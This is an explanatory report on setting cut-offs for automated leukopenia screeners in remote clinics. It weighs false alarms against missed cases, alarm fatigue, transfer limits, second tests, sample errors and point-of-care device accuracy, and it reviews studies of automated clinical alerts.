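The last term, t ÷ (1 − t), equals H ÷ B. At an exchange rate of 40, setting A scores 4.75 − 49.75/40, or 3.5 per 1,000 people, and setting B scores 3.9. Setting B is thus about as good as a device that found 3.9 of the five cases and raised no false alarms.

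Net benefit also allows a comparison with escalating everybody or nobody.

| False escalations that do as much harm as one true escalation does good | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.2 | Escalate nobody |
| 1.2 to 60 | Setting B |
| 60 to 3,800 | Setting A |
| More than 3,800 | Escalate everybody |

These ranges are wide, so a rough estimate of how many false alarms are acceptable per case caught may be enough. A doctor who would accept 10 unnecessary flights to save a patient should choose the same setting as one who would accept 50. Vickers and colleagues reason similarly about 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy. They guessed that most men would want a biopsy once their risk of cancer reached some threshold between 10% and 40%, and their statistical model did better across that range than biopsying everybody or nobody.

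*Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (Jalali, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes models trained on records from about 200,000 admissions at three hospitals to predict unplanned transfers to intensive care. With specificities of 91% to 93%, the models found between 56% and 63% of the patients, which the researchers considered too few to be useful. Lowering the specificity to 75% raised the sensitivity to between 80% and 85% but roughly tripled the number of alerts, which rose from 3.0 to 11 a day at one hospital. If 1% of admissions end in such a transfer, as the paper's figures suggest, the lower specificity produces roughly 55 to 90 extra false alerts for each extra patient found. That may be acceptable if an alert only brings a nurse to the bedside, but it would be much harder to defend if each alert meant moving the patient.

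### When staff ignore some of the alerts

So far, we have assumed that every alert leads to an escalation. The comparison changes if staff respond less often to alerts that are usually wrong, as they did in some studies of alarm fatigue. Suppose they act on 60% of setting A's alerts and 95% of setting B's.

| | Setting A, 60% response | Setting B, 95% response |
|---|---|---|
| Cases treated | 2.85 | 3.8 |
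| False escalations | 29.9 | 4.7 |

Fewer people are now treated under setting A, the more sensitive one, than under setting B, and it still causes six times as many false escalations. Setting A is therefore worse however missed cases are weighed against false alarms. More cases would be treated under setting A only if its response rate were above 80% (3.8 ÷ 4.75).

This assumes that staff ignore true and false alerts equally often, as they would if they had stopped trusting the device or had no time. A nurse who can often tell true alerts from false ones would do better. If she acted on 95% of setting A's true alerts and 30% of its false ones, she would treat 4.5 people and escalate 15 unnecessarily, which is better than setting B at an exchange rate of 40. A sensitive setting therefore suits places where staff can examine the patient, look up an earlier count, or take a temperature before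 acting.

Researchers can build response rates into the calculation. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of models meant to improve end-of-life care, used observed rates of action on true and false positives and allowed for patients who would get the right care without an alert. In the leukopenia example, if half of the people whom the device missed would reach hospital in time anyway because of a fever, setting A's extra 0.75 cases a week would be worth half as much. The operator would then need an exchange rate of about 120 to prefer setting A. Fewer people would reach help unaided in a remote place, so the correction should be smaller there, though probably not zero.

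### When the alert acts by itself

Now suppose that an alert books the flight automatically. Nobody can ignore it, so setting A sends all of its 4.75 cases a week to hospital and setting B sends all 4. Setting B sent more cases than setting A when staff had to act on the alerts, 3.8 against 2.85, but now it sends 0.75 fewer.

Setting A finds those 0.75 cases but also produces 44.8 more false escalations, about 60 for each extra case. Using it for a year would mean evacuating 39 more people with severe leukopenia and about 2,300 more without it. By ignoring 40% of the alerts, staff failed some patients but also spared 20 healthy people a week an unnecessary flight.

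At an exchange rate of 40, automating the response is still an improvement under either setting, because it reaches patients whom the staff would have neglected. Setting B remains the better choice. Automating the response and making the device more sensitive therefore need separate justifications, and the fact that a machine never gets tired is not enough to justify more false alarms.

After that step, a pilot still has to fly the patient to hospital, a nurse has to leave the clinic as an escort, the hospital has to find a bed, and a doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics. Under setting A, about 11 of every 12 patients who arrive do not have the condition. If the receiving doctors treated only 60% of these arrivals as urgent, the number of patients treated promptly would fall back to 2.85 a week, and this time the region would already have paid for the flights. A patient in a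 hospital bed is harder to overlook than a message on a screen, so the fall might well be smaller. But more patients get prompt treatment under setting A than under setting B only if the doctors' response rate under setting A is at least 84% of their rate under setting B.

### A limit on transfers

The decision rule treats each escalation separately and assumes the region can always manage one more. If the region could fly out only ten people a week, setting B would average nine alerts a week but exceed ten in roughly three weeks out of ten by chance. With seats given to whoever is flagged first, setting B would get about 3.7 cases a week to hospital. Setting A would produce 54.5 alerts a week for the same ten seats and get only 0.87 cases there. Setting A is more sensitive and would still detect nearly everyone with the condition, but most of them would not get a seat because healthy people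 would take most of the places.

The operator has to assign seats as the alerts come in, because a person with an ANC of 0.1 on Monday can't safely wait until Friday to learn whether somebody else's is lower. A strict cut-off is a simple way to keep some seats free. If the operator could wait until the end of the week, rank patients by their readings and send the ten with the lowest counts, setting A would do about as well as setting B.

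Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, estimated how much benefit is lost when staff have time to act on only some of a model's predictions. Their model predicted which patients at Stanford Hospital were likely to die within a year, so that doctors could talk with them about the care they wanted. The researchers simulated 5,000 days, using 178 admissions that a specialist nurse had reviewed. With time for only one conversation a day, the hospital in the simulation got just under half of the benefit it would have had without a limit. Each additional daily conversation added less, and at five a day the limit hardly mattered, because few days had more than four suitable patients.

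However, Jung and colleagues applied their limit only to the true positives. In the simulation, a conversation with a wrongly flagged patient cost money but never took the place of one with a patient who needed it. On an aircraft, a wrongly flagged patient would take the place of one who needed the flight, so the simulated figures probably understate the loss from a limit on flights.

They also found that an outpatient service that reached half of the patients the ward had missed brought more benefit than one more ward conversation a day, whatever the starting capacity. For the remote region, this suggests that letting a local health worker start antibiotics, if feasible, might be better than paying for an eleventh seat.

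*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the "realized" net benefit that remains under a capacity limit, such as three free intensive care beds. In one of its case studies, a hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive in a converted bed carries a higher penalty. A region that could borrow a military helicopter in an emergency would be in a similar position, and should reserve it for patients with the lowest counts.

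Some hospitals may prefer to fix the number of alerts and accept whatever sensitivity results. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* shows the effect of this choice on a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. To identify 90% of the deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients in one American database and 75 of every 100 in another. When it could flag only ten of every 100, it identified 52% of the deaths in the first database and 34% in the second. A sensitivity target can therefore overwhelm staff when a device moves to a new place. Capping alerts protects them from this, but more patients go unnoticed.

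### A second test before the flight

The choice between settings A and B is less stark if a second test can check the alerts. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, give the formulas for a sequence in which only people who are positive on the first test get the second, and only people who are positive on both count as positive:

Combined sensitivity = sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2

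Combined specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity 1) × (1 − specificity 2)

In one example, a rapid COVID-19 test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, and a laboratory test has 90% and 98%. Among 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, the rapid test alone gives 2,400 false positives. Retesting its positives in the laboratory reduces these to 48 but raises missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400.

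Suppose the remote clinic has a second test for leukopenia with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If it checks setting A's alerts, 4.3 true and 2.5 false escalations remain each week, and the PPV rises to 63%. This gives more true escalations and fewer false ones than setting B, but requires about 55 extra tests a week. A sensitive first test is much easier to justify if its alert leads to another test instead of a flight.

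People flagged under setting B should go straight to the aircraft without waiting for the second test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derives two thresholds for deciding when to test. Below the lower one, the condition is so unlikely that even a positive test would not justify treatment. Above the upper one, the condition is so likely that testing would do more harm than good, because it would wrongly reassure some people who have it. With an exchange rate of 40 and a second test that is instant and harmless, the thresholds are about 0.14% and 19%. A person flagged under setting A has a 9% chance of having the condition, which is between the thresholds, so they should have the test. Under setting B the chance is 45%, well above the upper threshold. If the second test took a day, the upper threshold would be lower.

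#### Errors that both tests share

The formulas assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose 20 of setting A's 50 weekly false alerts come from clotted samples, and the second test, run on the same samples, gets all 20 wrong again. Although it clears 95% of the other 30, more than 21 false escalations remain instead of 2.5, and the PPV falls from 63% to 17%.

The share of healthy people whom both tests flag is (1 − specificity 1) × (1 − specificity 2) plus the covariance. The covariance measures how much more often the tests are wrong together than they would be by chance. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) calculated such covariances for blood tests in pigs and cattle in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. Tests that work in similar ways tend to be wrong about the same animals, according to *An Iterative,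 Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Running the same device twice is the extreme case of this similarity. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that when a disease is so rare that one positive result means almost nothing, repeating the test can eventually give an accurate diagnosis, but only while the errors stay independent.

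Shared errors have the opposite effect on missed cases. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that when both tests must be positive, the combined sensitivity is higher if they tend to miss the same people. In the example, it could reach 90% instead of 85.5%. This gain does little to make up for the extra false alarms, because the second test was meant to remove them.

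The best second test is therefore one that fails for different reasons than the first. A fresh sample would reveal an error caused by a clot, and a different kind of analyser would reveal a fault in the device. Neither would prevent a false alarm for a healthy person whose count is naturally low, because the second count would correctly be low too. Taking the patient's temperature and asking about recent drugs might be more useful than another blood count, although a patient with very few neutrophils can be in danger before a fever appears.

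### Readings close to the cut-off

Even a faultless device gives slightly different readings for the same person. Suppose its random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the cut-off is an ANC of 0.5.

| True ANC | Chance that one reading is below 0.5 | Chance that the average of two is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.45 | 69% | 76% |
| 0.55 | 31% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 8% |
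| 0.80 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

The mistakes are concentrated near the cut-off, where they matter least. A person at 0.45 is in only slightly more danger than a person at 0.55, yet sensitivity gives a miss at 0.49 the same weight as a miss at 0.05. The patients whom setting A finds and setting B misses have readings closer to normal, so they probably have less to gain from a flight than the average patient with severe leukopenia. This further favors setting B, unless those patients' counts are still falling.

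Averaging two readings helps only if the error is random. If the device always reads 0.1 too low, someone with a true count of 0.55 will nearly always average below the cut-off, however many times the health worker repeats the test.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe a "believe the extreme" rule, under which only people with an unclear first result get a second test. A screener could escalate at once if the reading is below 0.3, do nothing if it is above 0.7, and request a second sample if it is in between. A second sample taken a day later would also show whether the count is falling, which a single reading can't show, however accurate it is.

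### A chemotherapy clinic and a village

The best setting depends heavily on who is being screened. The table applies the same two settings to 1,000 people in three places, again with invented prevalences.

| | Village | Region in the example | Chemotherapy clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an ANC below 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Setting A: true and false alerts | 0.95 and 50 | 4.75 and 50 | 190 and 40 |
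| Setting A: PPV | 2% | 9% | 83% |
| Setting B: true and false alerts | 0.8 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 160 and 4 |
| Setting B: PPV | 14% | 45% | 98% |
| Extra false alerts for each extra case under setting A | 300 | 60 | 1.2 |

If a missed case is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should use setting A and the village setting B. Setting A would still be right for the clinic if a missed case were only twice as bad. The clinic would also not need the second test, which would miss 19 true cases to prevent 38 false escalations. If a manufacturer tuned a device at the clinic and shipped it to the village without changing the cut-off, 49 of every 50 alerts there would be false.

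The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, which is unlikely. Metz warns that an ROC curve can depend on the mix of early and advanced disease and on how common normal variants are among healthy people. Many of the clinic's patients without severe leukopenia would still have counts of 0.6 or 0.7, close enough to the cut-off for random error to matter, so the specificity there would probably be below 95%. In the village, most healthy people would have counts far above the cut-off, so there might be fewer false alerts than the table predicts, though only a trial there could show how many.

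A health worker can also raise the prevalence among the people tested by choosing whom to test. *The impact of disease prevalence* (1979) recommends checking for the critical signs and symptoms first, so that a positive result is more likely to be correct. Suppose that 100 of the region's 1,000 people have a fever or take a drug that can lower the white count, including four of the five people with severe leukopenia. Testing only those 100 under setting A would give 3.8 true alerts and 4.8 false ones, almost the same as testing all 1,000 under setting B. This would take a tenth of the tests but would miss the fifth person, who has no fever yet and no other reason to be tested.

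## What can go wrong with a screener's result when no laboratory checks it?

Settings A and B had fixed sensitivity and specificity, but a real device is less reliable when there are few cells to count, when the sample is bad, or when the room is too hot. In a hospital, a technologist checks for such problems before phoning in the result. If an alert books an evacuation flight automatically, no person makes that check, so the device has to.

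### From a drop of blood to a flag

A leukopenia screener could be a small analyser that counts cells beside the patient. Remote clinics in northern Australia already use one, the HemoCue WBC DIFF, which weighs 1.3 kilograms. A health worker pricks a finger and fills a cuvette with 10 microlitres of blood. The white cells take up a stain, a camera photographs them, and software counts them and sorts them into five types. According to HemoCue (2024), the manufacturer, this takes no more than five minutes. PixCell Medical's HemoScreen passes the cells single file past a camera and also counts red cells and platelets.

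A screener could also use software that reads a blood film, a drop of blood smeared thinly on a glass slide and stained. An automated microscope finds and photographs the white cells, and a program assigns each one a type. This gives only the percentage of each type, so calculating the neutrophil count still requires a total white cell count from an analyser. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers* that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared such systems only as "pre-classifiers", so a skilled operator has to make the final decision about every cell. The clearance does not cover a screener that acts on the program's classification without that review.

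With either type, a program compares the count with a cut-off and raises a flag. Both small analysers would have trouble with the woman whose total was 0.8 ten days after chemotherapy. The HemoCue measures totals down to 0.3, but the supplier OneMed's data sheet, *HemoCue® WBC DIFF System*, states that the analyser shows the separate cell types only when the total is at least 1.0. It would not show whether her ANC was 0.56 or 0.08.

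The HemoScreen flags any total below 2.0 for further review. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel Point‐of‐Care Hematology Analyzer for Complete Blood Count*, Shean and Bennett (2025) tested the device in Utah and required someone to examine a blood film for each flagged sample. A remote clinic that followed the same rule would need someone to read films for most of the patients it was trying to find.

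### Few cells to count

Suppose a patient's total is 2.0, and 25 of the first 100 white cells on the film are neutrophils. The ANC is 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5, exactly at the most common cut-off. But another 100 cells from the same patient might include 20 neutrophils, or 31. The standard error of a share p among n cells is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 4.3 percentage points

The true share is probably within about two standard errors of 25%. *Failed Patient Run Addendum* (2017), a form for hospital laboratories in Washington State, gives more exact 95% limits, which the table converts to ANCs.

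| White cells counted | Neutrophil share, if 25% observed | ANC, if the total is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16–35% | 0.32–0.70 |
| 200 | 19–32% | 0.38–0.64 |
| 500 | 21–30% | 0.42–0.60 |
| 1,000 | 22–28% | 0.44–0.56 |

Halving the uncertainty in a cell count takes four times as many cells, and patients with leukopenia have the fewest white cells to count. In a comparison that Kim and colleagues review, a widely used blood-film reader, the Sysmex DI-60, counted 91 cells in severely leukopenic samples, and people counted 379. The reader was quick with these samples only because it counted so few cells.

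The small analysers have the same problem. Kur, Agersnap and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the HemoCue WBC DIFF in leukopenic patient samples*, calculated the device's random error from the number of cells it had counted. For neutrophil counts between 0.36 and 1.33, the error was 8.7% to 14.3%. The relative error of a count of n cells is about 1 ÷ √n, so the device had counted roughly 130 neutrophils at the lower error and 50 at the higher. At a true neutrophil count of 0.5, the error would be about 13%, and 95% of readings would fall between 0.37 and 0.63.

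Kur and colleagues concluded that the device can help doctors make decisions after chemotherapy. That seems reasonable, because a doctor, unlike a program that applies a single cut-off, can allow for an uncertain reading near the cut-off.

The HemoScreen is about as precise. García-Tardón, Sikkink and colleagues (2024), in *Hematological monitoring of oncology patients using the HemoScreen point of care analyser*, measured a neutrophil error of 7% to 8% on low-count control material. An earlier study of leukaemia patients, *The HemoScreen hematology point-of-care device is suitable for rapid evaluation* (2021), found errors of 3.6% to 8.4% and a correlation above 0.90 with a hospital analyser at the low end of the range.

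Film readers can also do well with low neutrophil counts. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* describes a test in Oslo on 106 samples with neutrophils below 2.0, in which the software's counts correlated closely with a reference method (R² = 0.958). However, software that read every count 30% too high could correlate just as closely, so the correlation doesn't show how often the software would misclassify a patient as above or below 0.5.

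Shean and Bennett's test is larger than García-Tardón's and covers more kinds of patients, but it provides little evidence about severe leukopenia. None of their 199 samples triggered the flag for a total white-cell count below 2.0, although 50 came from an infusion centre. Other flags appeared on 40 samples. Staff examined 30 films after a flag for abnormal cells and found such cells in 14. Three samples produced no result.

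Errors may be larger outside the laboratory. *Validation of point-of-care tests used at in-home assessments among older adults* compared the HemoCue with routine laboratory testing. With finger-prick blood, the average totals differed by only 0.08, but the neutrophil counts differed by 0.93 in one direction and the lymphocyte counts by 0.81 in the other. The ANC can therefore be wrong even when the total is accurate. The software may have been mistaking one type of cell for the other. Most of these people presumably had normal counts, and the error should be smaller when there are fewer cells to confuse.

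### Searching the whole film for blasts

A low white count is sometimes the first sign of leukaemia. The blood film may then contain immature cells called blasts, but perhaps only a few. In *Advantages of AI-based whole blood film scanning for blast detection*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of finding them at a Beijing hospital. They collected 157 samples with white counts of 2.0 or less, and experts confirmed blasts in 17.

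| Method | Cases found, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Cygnus film reader, whole film | 17 |
| Cygnus film reader, 200 cells | 9 |
| DI-60 film reader, 200 cells | 8 |
| Hospital analyser's blast flag | 8 |

The 200-cell modes scan mainly the thin part of the film, where cells lie in a single layer. Only 32% of the blasts were there, and the rest were towards the thick end. Many samples also ran out of cells, so the Cygnus reached its target of 200 in only 61% of samples. The two readers missed different patients, so using both in 200-cell mode would have found 11 of the 17 cases. Scanning the whole film took ten minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes for a person.

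Seventeen cases are too few to establish that whole-film scanning finds every case. A method that finds 80% of cases would find all 17 about once in 44 attempts. The experts also seem to have worked mainly from what the machines had found. If so, the results would not include blasts that every machine missed. The authors' affiliations include the hospital and the company that makes the Cygnus, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

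False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using these methods without a specialist. Of the 45 samples the hospital analyser flagged for blasts, eight contained them, a PPV of 18%. Every film-reading mode also misclassified some other cells as blasts, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to settings deliberately chosen to favour sensitivity. In Beijing, experts corrected these mistakes and had fresh samples, less than two hours old and kept at 18 to 22°C.

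The study gives good reason to look. Some of the 17 patients were not on cancer or blood-disease wards, and some had come in with a fever, a cough or mouth ulcers. Patients like these might well come to a remote clinic, where a device that reported only a low total count would give no sign of leukaemia.

### What a technologist would notice

Many wrong results start with a bad sample. Medical Lab Management's *Proper QC of Hematology Critical Values* (2016) cites estimates that 46% to 68% of laboratory testing errors occur before analysis. It advises staff to check the sample behind every critically low white count, even if the analyser raises no flag, because all analysers miss some clots.

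Running the same sample again is much less useful. Staff at a New York hospital repeated more than 950 blood-count and clotting tests that had given critical results, and 97% to 100% of the blood counts were still critical. The hospital stopped routine repeats, and the median time to report a critical blood count fell by more than half. Repeating the test also doesn't correct for a clot in the sample, which affects both runs.

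#### Clots, clumps and diluted blood

Clots trap cells, so the analyser counts too few. How often samples clot depends on who takes the blood and how. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics* found clots in 2.08% of 12,402 samples at an Ethiopian hospital. *An Overview of Complete Blood Count Sample Rejection Rates* reports that staff at another laboratory rejected only about 0.2% of 231,008 samples for clotting. At the Ethiopian rate, the region that screens 1,000 people a week would have about 21 clotted samples a week, compared with five people with severe leukopenia, though not every clot would push the count below 0.5.

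White cells can also stick together in the tube. *Multidimensional Tracing of Error Sources and Structured Corrective Strategies for Leukocyte Count* explains that the clumps are often too large for an analyser to count, so the result is falsely low. The usual trigger is cold or EDTA, the chemical that keeps the blood from clotting. Aljohani, Alfetayeh and Alwasaidi (2025), in *Neutrophil Aggregation in a Relapsed Case of Idiopathic Thrombocytopenic Purpura*, describe a 67-year-old man who appeared to have too few neutrophils because they had clumped. Clumping is rare, and a technologist can confirm it by looking at a blood film. If EDTA is the cause, finger-prick blood that goes straight into a cuvette should avoid the problem.

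If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a drip, the fluid can dilute the sample. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* describes the typical pattern, in which all the counts fall together, then recover in the next undiluted sample. The HemoScreen could in principle detect this, because it also measures haemoglobin and platelets. The HemoCue WBC DIFF counts only white cells, so a diluted sample would look like leukopenia.

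#### The wrong patient and the wrong cells

About one tube in 1,000 contains blood from someone other than the person on the label, according to *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, and the true rate is probably higher. Such an error causes a false leukopenia alert only if the blood comes from someone with a low white-cell count. With the prevalences in the earlier example, this would happen about once in 200,000 samples in the region but once in 5,000 at the chemotherapy clinic. The patient with the low count might get no alert. A finger-prick test makes it harder to mix up samples, but a health worker can still enter the wrong name.

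Laboratories look for sample mix-ups with a delta check, which compares a patient's result with their last one. A screener could do this automatically if it had the patient's earlier counts. But a genuine drop after chemotherapy also fails a delta check, and a new patient has no earlier count to compare. Medical Lab Management notes that delta checks catch fewer mislabelled samples than laboratories once thought.

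Other cells can make a white-cell count falsely high, so a patient whose count is really low may get no alert. Red cells normally lose their nucleus before they enter the blood, but in some illnesses immature red cells that still have one also circulate. Kur and colleagues found that the HemoCue counted some of these as lymphocytes. This raised the total white-cell count but not the absolute neutrophil count (ANC), which is another reason to prefer an ANC cut-off.

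#### What the device can detect

The HemoCue does detect some faults. Flinders University's *HemoCue WBC DIFF Common Error Codes* (2020), a guide for remote Australian clinics, lists codes for dirty optics, a low battery, and an image the software can't fully analyse, perhaps because of an air bubble. According to the guide, staff should verify the sample by a laboratory method if an image problem persists with a new cuvette.

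| Problem | Could a screener detect it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Air bubble, dirty optics, low battery | Usually | Fix the fault and repeat the test |
| Clot or clumped white cells | Sometimes, from unusual images or signals | A film or a new sample |
| Drip fluid | Perhaps, if it also measures red cells and platelets | A new sample from the other arm |
| Another patient's blood | Only if it has an earlier count that differs clearly | A new sample |
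| Immature red cells | Sometimes | A film |
| A low count that is normal or expected for this patient | No, unless it has the records | Earlier counts and the patient's history |

No new sample can settle the last problem in the table, so it matters that users follow HemoCue's advice to interpret every white count in light of the patient's history and other clinical signs.

Results need particular care in the patients most likely to have severe leukopenia. Flinders University's *HemoCue WBC DIFF Sample Collection Issues & Interferences* (2020) warns that results may be uncertain in patients taking chemotherapy or other drugs that suppress the immune system. Staff should watch for flags, note the uncertainty in the record and tell the doctor to interpret the result cautiously. If the alert goes directly to an aircraft dispatcher, no doctor receives that warning.

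### Heat, batteries and distance

HemoCue specifies a room temperature of 18 to 25°C for finger-prick samples, and up to 30°C for blood from an EDTA tube. Afternoons in Australia's tropical north are usually hotter than that, so a clinic there needs air conditioning and reliable electricity. The cuvettes can be stored at 15 to 35°C, or at up to 50°C for four weeks if unopened. A single-packed cuvette is usable for ten minutes after opening. Dust is also likely to be a problem for any device that needs a clean camera image.

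The HemoCue can run on six batteries, but the manufacturer estimates that a set lasts about 20 tests. Screening 1,000 people a week on battery power would take 300 batteries a week. The device can send results over a wired network connection. If that connection fails, the health worker can still read the result on the screen, but an automatic request for a flight may never arrive, so the clinic would need a way to find out that it hadn't.

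Training matters too, even for a device that is easy to operate. In the Ethiopian laboratory, staff had not properly mixed the blood with the anticoagulant in 4.75% of the samples checked for this fault. Trained laboratory workers ran all of Shean and Bennett's tests. Other staff have since used the HemoScreen at more than 20 sites, but the paper doesn't report how accurate their results were.

#### Unfamiliar patients and slides

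A device may also be used on patients unlike those in its trials. Severe anaemia can trigger flags on the HemoCue, and immature red cells are more common where many people have thalassaemia. If many results were flagged, the clinic could neither trust them nor have them checked at a nearby laboratory.

Film-reading software can fail just because another laboratory prepares or photographs its slides differently. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 image-recognition models on white blood cells. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model, using images from one source, and then tested it on images from three other sources. The score combined missed and misidentified cells across five cell types, with 1 being perfect. Every model scored at least 0.98 on the original source, but scores fell by 34% to 72%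 on the other three. The best model scored 0.45 on a collection that included smartphone photographs, which a remote clinic might use.

Some of these mistakes would hide leukopenia. Two versions of one model recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes from unfamiliar sources and mistook some of the rest for neutrophils. Suppose a patient has a total white cell count of 2.0, of which 20% are neutrophils and the rest lymphocytes, giving an ANC of 0.4. If the software called 80% of the lymphocytes neutrophils, it would report an ANC of 1.68 and send no alert.

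The models' confidence was also misleading on unfamiliar images, where it differed from their actual accuracy by 35 percentage points on average, compared with less than half a point on familiar ones. A screener therefore can't safely use its own confidence to decide which cases need a person. Adjusting the confidence reduced the gap to seven points, but this requires someone to correctly label images from the new source.

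Sharma and Tapadiva tested research models without retraining them for each laboratory, so a finished commercial product might do better. An analyser such as the HemoCue, with its own cuvettes and camera, should also be less vulnerable than software that has to read whatever slides a clinic can make. But *WBCBench 2026* (2026), a competition for such software, also describes rare cell types and differences in imaging conditions as unsolved problems.

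#### When the laboratory is no better

Remote clinics may not have a reliable laboratory result to compare with the screener's. Flinders University supports HemoCue devices at 20 clinics in Australia's Northern Territory. In 2017, it found that laboratories either did not report more than a quarter of tests from remote communities or reported them as unreliable or unsuitable. Long journeys had spoiled many of the samples. An imperfect count within five minutes may be much more useful than a more accurate laboratory count that never arrives.

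The clinics also limit who gets the test. Under Flinders University's *Clinical Protocol for HemoCue WBC DIFF Use* (2020), staff may run it for certain patients, such as those with possible sepsis or those who are unwell while on chemotherapy, but must otherwise ask a doctor first. In *Impact of point-of-care testing for white blood cell count on triage* (2019), doctors reviewed 60 past cases of possible infection with and without the device's results. The results changed 24 decisions, 20 of them by avoiding an unnecessary evacuation. This is good evidence that a white count can help a doctor who also knows the patient's symptoms. The study didn't test whether the count alone is enough to make the decision, and it covered infection in general, not severe leukopenia.

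### Which limit applies at the bedside?

Hospitals offer little guidance on where to set a screener's cut-off. Fewer than a quarter of the US hospitals in Osher and Kost's survey listed any limits for bedside tests, and at most 2% of all the hospitals listed limits for bedside white cell counts.

For some other tests, hospitals used different limits at the bedside and in the laboratory. Of 27 hospitals with both limits for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, ten set a lower one at the bedside, so the alert would come sooner. For low haemoglobin, five of 23 set a higher limit at the bedside, which also made the alert come sooner. For low ionised calcium, 13 of 21 set a lower bedside limit, so a patient had to be further from normal to trigger an alert. All 20 hospitals with both limits for potassium used the same ones in both places.

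A limit different from the laboratory's can make sense if a device consistently reads high or low, or if the bedside result is harder to verify. Osher and Kost found that the lists rarely asked staff to confirm a bedside result on a second device. Someone programming a leukopenia screener might therefore copy the laboratory's limit of 0.5, even though laboratory staff would normally check the sample before phoning about a result that low.

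## What has happened when automated alerts were acted on without a specialist?

No published trial appears to have tested a leukopenia screener with authority to escalate cases in a remote setting. The closest studies of low white counts either tested devices that could not escalate cases or let an alert start treatment in a hospital with many doctors. The best evidence for remote clinics comes from studies of other diseases.

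### The nearest cases for low white counts

An emergency department in Reno, Nevada, has come fairly close to letting an alert start treatment. *Evaluation of a Febrile Neutropenia Protocol Implemented at Triage* (Stramel-Stafford, Townsend and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist that nurses there began using in March 2016 to spot arriving patients who might have a fever and too few neutrophils. Fever scores one point, and a total of two or more is positive. The nurse then starts a standard set of blood tests and cultures and notifies both the doctor and a pharmacist. If the doctor has not ordered antibiotics within 15 minutes, the pharmacist orders them. The protocol doesn't require anyone to know the patient's absolute neutrophil count first.

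The median time from arrival to the first antibiotic fell from 174 minutes to 109. Deaths within 30 days fell from 14 of 77 patients to 4 of 53, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). None of the 20 patients who screened positive and had a pharmacist's consultation died, but comparing them with all 77 earlier patients is unfair because the group of 20 leaves out people the checklist missed. The four patients who died in the later group were all among the other 33, some of whom may have been too ill to answer the nurse's questions.

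This study can't provide a PPV because it included only patients who turned out to have a fever and an ANC below 1.0. It therefore left out anyone the checklist wrongly flagged and the pharmacist treated unnecessarily. Many patients could have been wrongly flagged, since 1,137 of the 1,755 visits with a diagnosis code for neutropenia, cancer or chemotherapy involved no neutropenia. The checklist also missed people. Nurses did not complete it for 10 of the 53 later patients, and only 65% of the negative results were accurate.

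By contrast, a Danish hospital had patients test their blood at home but made every decision itself. *Home self-testing of complete blood counts in patients with breast cancer* (Friis-Hansen, Bjørck and colleagues, 2024) reports on 39 patients trained to use a HemoScreen, the small analyser described earlier. Eight withdrew, including one who could not get any of three instruments to work, and the other 31 did 161 tests at home. Their white cell and neutrophil counts were close enough to the hospital's to guide treatment, but their platelet counts were not. The patients sent photographs of the screen through an app because the hospital's security rules prohibited a direct connection. Those interviewed thought the results "cannot stand alone" and wanted to discuss them with a doctor.

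A study run from Cambridge, England, is measuring the accuracy of a finger-prick test for neutropenic sepsis. It is listed in the ISRCTN trial registry and is due to finish in December 2026. The researchers hope that patients will eventually use the test at home and avoid unnecessary antibiotics and hospital visits, but this study won't show what happens when someone acts on the result.

### A score that calls the rapid response team

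Hospitals have given more authority to software that predicts which ward patients are about to get much worse. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical care staff who hurry to such patients, usually after a nurse or doctor phones. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the software now calls the team.

The software is the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic's electronic record system. It combines 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches about 60, the team gets an alert on their phones. According to a 2024 article in Becker's Hospital Review, a committee chose this threshold by watching how often the alerts fired and for which patients, and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. The committee sent the alerts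 to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor, to avoid delay and extra paperwork.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that patients with high scores do not trigger an alert if they are already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or if they have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

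Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), they studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the alerts began, the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

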